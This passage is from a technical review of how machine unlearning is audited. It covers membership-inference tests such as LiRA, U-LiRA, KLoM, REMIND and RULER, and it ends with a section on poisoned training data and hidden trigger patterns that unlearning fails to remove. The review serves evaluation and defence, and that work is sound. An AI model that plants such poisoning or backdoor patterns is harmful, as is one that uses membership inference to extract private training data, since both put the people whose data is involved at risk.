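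Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, cut the number of shadow models needed for the two distributions to two. Their test, A-LiRA, works on one image at a time:

1. Train one model with the image and one without it.
2. Make 100 altered copies of the image by flipping, rotating and shifting it.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the first model's confidence scores on the copies, and another to the second model's.
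4. Take the target model's highest score on any copy, and calculate the likelihood ratio.

Another 30 models are trained to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA took 0.53 GPU hours per image, compared with 4.76 for LiRA with 512 shadow models. At a 1% false positive rate, A-LiRA detected 10.3% of members and LiRA detected 9.7%.

A-LiRA saves time only when testing eight or fewer images. The figure of 4.76 hours assumes new shadow models for every image, but one shared pool of 512 models can be used to test the whole dataset in about the same total time. Gu and colleagues rejected a shared pool because it weakened LiRA in their experiments, but the main CIFAR-10 results for both LiRA and U-LiRA come from shared pools.

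A-LiRA also measures a different kind of variation, because its scores on the copies show how one network responds to small changes in a picture, not how much networks differ between training runs. This matters little when models that kept the picture score far above models that never saw it, but the shortcut can easily fail once unlearning narrows that gap. In the running example, a randomly chosen model that kept the photograph (average score 5) would score below one that never saw it (average 1) only about 0.2% of the time. After unlearning lowers the first average to 2.5, that happens 14% of the time.

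As published, A-LiRA is a version of LiRA, not U-LiRA, because its "in" model trains on the image without unlearning it. But Gu and colleagues used it to judge unlearned models, so their evaluation has the same blind spot as other tests whose shadow models don't undergo unlearning.

They found that unlearning pushed some retained examples in differentially private models past the guaranteed limit on ε, but their way of counting violations makes a few unavoidable. They had about 250 models with each example and 250 without, and they took the largest ratio of true to false positive rate at any threshold. Even if an example left no trace, there is about a 2% chance that at least eight of its "in" scores lie above the second-highest "out" score. At that threshold the ratio is 8 or more, which exceeds the limit of e², or 7.4, for ε = 2. A failure rate of a few per cent would therefore need confidence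 limits to show that the models violated the guarantee. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues has such limits.

### A rank test with an exact average

*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not use Gaussians. Its system, MoME, recognises the same person or vehicle across cameras. During training, MoME stores what it learns from the forget set in separate parameters, which the developer can later switch off. The developer has to know in advance which people to remove.

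To check the result, they train shadow models by the same procedure without the removed examples, and rank the target model's loss among theirs. For one removed example, the score is

r = (½ + number of shadow models with a lower loss) / (number of shadow models + 1)

with ties counting as half. With nine shadow models, r is 0.05 if the target has the lowest loss of all, which suggests memorisation, and 0.95 if it has the highest. The test statistic, called Forgetting-Rank, is the average of r over the forget set. If the target model is interchangeable with the shadow models, every position in the ranking is equally likely, and the expected average is exactly ½. This holds whatever shape the losses have, so a badly fitting curve cannot distort it.

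Chen and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity by deliberately breaking the separation. In one control, they let 14 of the 676 people due for removal (2%) influence the part of the model that should not have seen them. All 14 ranked among the 15 most suspicious people by average r. The leak did not show in the overall average until 5% of the people were affected.

The statistic's main weakness, as that gap shows, is that it is an average. Opposite errors can also cancel. With many shadow models, the expected r is about 0.14 for a photograph whose score is 1.5 standard deviations too high and about 0.86 for one whose score is 1.5 too low. A forget set with equal numbers of each would average ½, as if unlearning had been perfect. Anyone who uses the test should look at the individual ranks.

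The expected average rank also doesn't show how far an observed average may differ from it by chance. All the ranks for a forget set come from one target model, so they tend to move together, and an average of 0.45 may or may not be meaningful. U-LiRA finds the most informative scores for each example by learning what unlearned models look like, which the rank test does not do. The rank test is best suited to a developer who already has a strong reason to expect exact unlearning and wants to catch mistakes.

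### Models too large to train again

Hayes and colleagues could run U-LiRA on PaLM 2 only because they fine-tuned an existing model on about 1,000 examples. They report a total of 2,400 models, which they get by multiplying 20 comparison models by 20 original models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods. That total seems to count pairs of models, since the procedure they describe needs only 40 fine-tuning runs and 120 unlearning runs. The test covers only data used in fine-tuning. Testing whether a language model has unlearned part of its original training text would require repeating the pre-training many times.

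*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) studies membership tests at a larger scale. Jebreel and colleagues list it among the studies in which LiRA beat other tests at very low false positive rates. As its title indicates, it covers moderately large models, and it deals with membership rather than unlearning.

When training even a few shadow models takes too much compute, a tester might get the reference distribution from the target model itself. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, query the target model on images similar to the one being tested, taken from held-out data or an image generator. They use those scores in place of scores from models that never saw the tested image. This assumes that the target model scores the similar images much as it would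 have scored the tested image if it had never seen it.

Neighbours have to be chosen carefully, because a picture that is too different is a poor stand-in for the original, while one that is too similar may get a high score because the model memorised the original. Rita and colleagues report much better results than an earlier test that also used only one trained model, and results not far below those of LiRA's offline form. But their results for generated images come from the best of 36 combinations of generator settings, and a tester without membership labels would not know which one to pick. Their experiments are also limited to image classifiers and use deliberately mislabelled images.

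The method would be less reliable after unlearning, because raising the error on one photograph can also raise it on similar ones. The neighbours' scores would then move with the score they are used to check, and the trace would look smaller than it is. Rita and colleagues got better results by scoring the neighbours on an early version of the model, saved before it had memorised much. A developer could avoid this problem by using such a version, which unlearning would not have changed, but an outsider would not have one.

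## What tests of other signals find

U-LiRA uses only the model's confidence score on the exact example the developer removed. The example could also leave a trace in the model's answers to altered copies, in the layers before the output, or in how the model handles other examples. Several tests look for such traces, and their designers often report finding them in models that had passed an output test. Most of those output tests were population tests, which miss a lot that U-LiRA detects, so the results don't show that U-LiRA would have missed the same traces.

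### Distances between output distributions

KLoM, which stands for KL divergence of margins, is the closest of these tests to U-LiRA. *Attribute-to-Delete* introduced it to measure how far unlearned models are from retrained ones, image by image:

1. Train 100 models on all the data, and unlearn the same forget set from each.
2. Train another 100 models without the forget set.
3. For one image, record each model's margin, meaning how strongly it favours the correct class over the others.
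4. Sort the margins of each group into 20 bins, and compare the two histograms.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KLoM = sum over all bins b of p_b × log(p_b / q_b)

where p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b is the share of unlearned ones. Identical histograms score 0. An empty bin counts as a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

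In the running example, the photograph's scores follow N(1, 1) under retrained models and N(2.5, 1) under unlearned ones. The KL divergence between these distributions is 1.5² / 2, or about 1.1. It is the same if over-forgetting lowers the unlearned models' average to −0.5, so neither KLoM nor U-LiRA's accuracy shows the direction of the error.

The two tests differ most on damaged models. *Attribute-to-Delete* gives the hypothetical example of a model that assigns every image a margin of 7 after unlearning. U-LiRA classifies every image as removed, so it is right about all the removed images and wrong about all the others, for an accuracy of 50%. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent with a high enough learning rate brought U-LiRA's accuracy almost to 50%, but the model's accuracy on validation images fell by about 20 percentage points. KLoM would penalise both models because neither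 behaves like a retrained model. In the hypothetical example, U-LiRA's 50% correctly indicates that there is no leakage, but wrongly suggests that the model matches a retrained one.

A ruined model can also get a good KLoM score if the score is calculated only on the forget set. For each unlearning method, the researchers picked the settings with the best KLoM scores on the removed images that the method handled worst. On one forget set of 500 related images, the settings chosen for gradient ascent produced a model with 10.92% accuracy, close to guessing among ten classes, while retrained models reached 88.46%. Calculating KLoM on retained and held-out images too, as in the main experiments, guards against this.

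*Attribute-to-Delete* lists several other advantages of KLoM over U-LiRA. The clearest is that KLoM doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. It also needs only about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA, and can test a forget set of related images. Both of these advantages come from fixing the forget set, which a tester could also do with U-LiRA. Another listed advantage is that KLoM scores each image separately, which U-LiRA also does with its membership probability.

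Histograms make small differences hard to measure. If the average score of an almost unlearned photograph is 0.3 standard deviations too high, the true divergence is only 0.045. A single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.00001), or 0.07, which is more than the true divergence. Wide bins can also hide differences. The researchers limited margins to between −100 and 100. If the 20 bins cover that whole range, each is 10 units wide, and N(4, 1) and N(6, 1) both fall almost entirely between 0 and 10. KLoM would then be near zero, even though a likelihood-ratio test can distinguish the two groups 84% of the time.

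The researchers used KLoM on nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, three random and six containing related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning and SCRUB often scored worse overall than the unchanged original model. The separate scores for each group of images help to explain why. Fine-tuning matched retraining well on retained and held-out images but barely changed the model's behaviour on the forget set, which suggests residual memory of the removed images. A high score on held-out images, however, can only reflect a general change in the model, because it never trained on them.

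A method called oracle matching scored much better on KLoM. It trains the model towards the outputs that a retrained model gives on the removed images and on a sample of retained ones, and it came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. With oracle matching, images that reached their targets usually stayed there, whereas SCRUB often overshot. Unlike the stopping rule that Hayes and colleagues tried on random strings, oracle matching can pull an example back once it has gone too far.

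Oracle matching needs a retrained model, so the practical version predicts the targets instead. The predictions came from 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The compute figures exclude this one-time training, though 1,000 models were enough for good results. Predicting how each image affects the model's output on that same image was enough for random forget sets, but sets of related images also required predicting how each image affects the output on the others.

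### Slightly altered images

Hsu and colleagues add a little random noise to a removed image to make 100 altered copies, then calculate

r = (share of copies the unlearned model labels correctly) / (share a retrained model labels correctly)

They call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. They tested for it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and 100 ImageNet classes with 1,300 images each. In each test, they removed half the images in one class.

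On the full CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed high after fine-tuning on the retain set and after CF-k, much as it was before unlearning. But a population test had already detected both failures. This test uses a classifier trained to tell training images from test images by the model's outputs. It missed 22.5% of the removed images after retraining, but only 0.10% after fine-tuning and 0.42% after CF-k, so neither method came close to passing. EU-k's ratio followed much the same pattern as SCRUB's, but the population test missed only 0.87% of the removed images after EU-k.

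The strongest evidence for the new measure comes from a method called NTK, which Hsu and colleagues could run only on the small dataset. NTK came close to retraining on the usual measures of accuracy, with an average gap of 3.2 percentage points, but its ratio stayed above 1. Even for NTK, though, the population test missed 16% of the removed images, compared with 27% after retraining. Hsu and colleagues did not run U-LiRA.

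The ratio also needs a better baseline. In the main results, retraining scores exactly 1 because the retrained model is compared with itself. Two separately retrained models would disagree on some noisy images by chance. One might recognise 60 of the 100 copies and the other 50, giving a ratio of 1.2 even though neither had memorised the image. Exact unlearning makes the distributions of models identical, but individual models can still disagree, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues say.

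Averaging the ratios can also give a result above 1 when neither model recognises more copies overall. Suppose the unlearned model recognises 80 copies of one image and 40 of another, and the retrained model does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although each model recognises 120 copies in total. An average slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence. The finding that more than 7% of removed CIFAR-10 images showed residual knowledge is also weak evidence, unless the share for a second retrained model is much lower.

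A ratio above 1 could also arise because further training on the retained half of the class makes the model better at recognising any noisy image from that class. If so, held-out images from the class would show a similar ratio.

Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, a method that trains on the retain set while raising the error on altered copies of the removed images. They aim for a ratio of 1 or less and consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it, although over-forgetting is also a privacy failure. After RURK, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified 14.6% of the removed images, compared with 9.5% after retraining.

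Altered copies may still be worth testing, and U-LiRA could include them. A tester would query the shadow models on the same copies and fit the reference distributions to the resulting scores. This would show whether the copies reveal anything that the original image does not.

### The loss around a removed text

*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It makes 15 variants of a text by replacing some of its words with similar ones, measures the model's loss on the original and the variants, and summarises the results in 14 numbers, such as the average loss and how much the loss varies. A small classifier uses these numbers to sort texts into removed, retained and held-out. The classifier learns from up to 1,000 labelled examples for each collection of texts, so REMIND is a population test.

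Changing a few words tended to alter the loss less for removed texts than for retained or held-out texts. The table shows how well one version of the classifier, a random forest, distinguished removed texts from all the others. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. WMDP contains texts about dangerous subjects, TOFU contains facts about invented authors, and MUSE contains news and books. ELM, RMU and SimNPO are unlearning methods for language models.

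| Texts | Unlearning method | AUC for removed texts |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | ELM | 1.00 |
| WMDP | RMU | 0.94 |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 0.85 |
| MUSE, news | SimNPO | 0.83 |
| TOFU, 10% removed | SimNPO | 0.75 |
| MUSE, books | SimNPO | 0.57 |
| TOFU, 5% removed | SimNPO | 0.54 |

The results range from almost perfect to almost useless, and the best are the hardest to interpret. WMDP has no held-out set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead. If the test questions differ in style or subject from the removed texts, a classifier could separate them without detecting any trace of training. Running the same classifier on a retrained model would show whether it did, but the experiments did not include one.

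The comparison with older tests also makes REMIND look stronger than it is. On average, REMIND identified held-out texts with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.21 for a test based on how well a text compresses. But 0.21 is well below chance, so reversing that test's rule would give 0.79. REMIND's advantage is larger for removed texts, at 0.81 against 0.64. The comparison didn't include U-LiRA. Cohen and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for using only the exact text, but they don't show that it misses anything REMIND finds.

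The REMIND paper's title calls the signal residual memorisation, but the flat loss around removed texts is more likely to be a mark of the unlearning method. A model retrained without those texts would treat them like held-out ones, but here they differ from both held-out and retained texts. Unlearning seems to have made the model less sensitive to their wording. If a method suppresses a whole subject, the loss might be equally flat around a new text on that subject, even though the model never trained on it. Testing such texts would show whether the signal identifies particular documents or only subjects. REMIND could still help an outsider work out what a developer tried to remove, which may itself be sensitive.

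### Representations inside the network

A network turns each input into a series of internal representations, which are lists of numbers, before it produces an answer. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare the last of these lists across models. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Their main measure is

M₂ = (average similarity for removed records) − (median similarity for retained records)

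where each similarity compares a record's representation in the unlearned model with its representation in a retrained one. The original and retrained models start from the same random weights, because otherwise their internal numbers would not line up. Cosma and Finke read a value of 0 as successful unlearning and a negative value as residual memorisation.

The experiments used small networks trained on ten tables of data, including medical and financial records, with ten runs for each. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning or SCRUB was then used to remove a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and statistically significant in ten.

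All four methods had passed the output test, a population test that used one loss threshold for all records and had an average accuracy between 48.6% and 53.9%. Passing was probably easy because the models had hardly overfitted. After fine-tuning, for instance, they were right on about 85% of retained records and 84% of test records. Such a test might have been close to chance even before unlearning. Cosma and Finke did not try U-LiRA.

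The internal differences are tiny, and they depend on how the researchers calculate M₂. The table gives results for removing 5% of the records. The second column uses the published formula, the third replaces the median with an average, and the fourth uses the published formula on models trained in small batches, as most networks are.

| Method | Published formula | Average instead of median | Small-batch training |
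|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.00097 | +0.00053 | +0.00575 |
| NegGrad+ | −0.00203 | +0.00033 | −0.00195 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.00134 | −0.00003 | +0.00536 |
| SCRUB | −0.00122 | +0.00007 | +0.00640 |

M₂ subtracts a median from an average, so it can be negative even when the two groups are identical. Suppose nine of ten retained records have a similarity of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.980. The median is 0.999 and the average is 0.9971. If the removed records have the same ten values, M₂ is −0.0019, about the size of the published results. The real data also have a tail of low values. When Cosma and Finke used averages for both groups, only 3 of the 12 results stayed significant and 5 changed sign.

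They defend the median by showing that M₂ is centred near zero for pairs of retrained models. But those pairs started from different random weights, so their similarities may not be distributed as lopsidedly as those in the main experiment. A better check would compare removed records with held-out ones in the same pair of models, using averages for both.

Two further results suggest that M₂ is not detecting leftover memory. Unlearning generally moved the removed records' representations further from those of the retrained model than they were before. M₂ also grew in magnitude when unlearning was more aggressive. For gradient ascent on census data, it went from −0.0001 at the lowest learning rate to −0.0211 at the highest. Memory of the removed records should shrink as unlearning gets stronger, so this growth looks like disturbance caused by the unlearning method.

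Cosma and Finke also propose M₄, which does not need a retrained model. It measures how close each removed record's representation is to its nearest retained neighbour, then ranks that closeness among the same measurements for retained records. They expect an average rank of 0.5 after successful unlearning. The most striking result came from a network trained to classify faces by gender. Before unlearning, photographs of people chosen for removal had an average rank between 0.73 and 0.94. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91, while SCRUB lowered it to 0.24 in one case.

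A high rank might mean that the network learned to recognise the person, or only that the person's photographs resemble many others in the dataset. On the tabular datasets, retrained models had about the same ranks as unlearned ones, which Cosma and Finke attribute to the shape of the data. A high M₄ therefore means little until the tester compares it with the value for a retrained model.

A rank near 0.5 also doesn't show that a model has memorised little. Models trained on CIFAR-100 had ranks of about 0.49 before unlearning, which Cosma and Finke take as a sign of little or no memorisation. But Feldman and Zhang, using many more images from the same dataset, found over 18,000 images with memorisation scores above 0.25. M₄ probably misses ordinary memorisation of single images, so a developer should not use it to decide that unlearning is unnecessary.

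These results do not rule out traces inside a network. A developer who publishes a model's weights or internal representations has good reason to look for them, because U-LiRA uses neither. For models where only the answers are available, Cosma and Finke say they have not shown an exploitable risk.

### The effects of corrupted training data

A training example can also affect how a model treats other inputs. Corrupted training data are useful for testing this because the harm usually appears on inputs outside the forget set. For instance, mislabelled photographs of trucks could make a model worse at recognising any truck.

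Pawelczyk, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether unlearning corrupted training examples removes their effects on the model. Methods that had done well in earlier evaluations, including membership tests, failed to remove these effects for several kinds of corruption. The researchers saw some signs that unlearning could help, but concluded that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining".

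This is the clearest case of a trace that U-LiRA could miss by design. If unlearning brought the score of every mislabelled truck back to its reference distribution, U-LiRA would be right only half the time, even if the model still misclassified more new trucks than a retrained model does. But the study does not show that this happens. It contrasts its results with earlier membership results, which come from a literature that relied mostly on population tests. U-LiRA+, which tests deliberately mislabelled texts, found large traces on those texts after several unlearning methods. A model that still makes errors because of corrupted examples may well fail U-LiRA on those examples too.

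The source of the remaining errors is also uncertain. Unlearning can damage a model even when the forget set is clean, so poor accuracy afterwards could be new damage rather than a leftover effect of the corruption. A tester could separate the two by unlearning an equal number of clean examples and measuring how much accuracy falls. The evidence for a leftover effect is stronger if the model makes an error that only the corrupted data could have taught, such as giving a particular wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in an image.

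A later benchmark, *MUBox* (2025), found that how well unlearning works depends heavily on the kind and amount of corruption. It tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and with hidden patterns of this sort, and assumed that the developer already knew which images were corrupted. With wrong labels, l1-sparse unlearning gave the best balance between removing the effect and keeping the model accurate. Another method, PGU, lost test accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. A method that handled a smaller or different case may therefore fail on a new one, so a developer who discovers corrupted data should measure the harmful behaviour directly as well as running a membership test.
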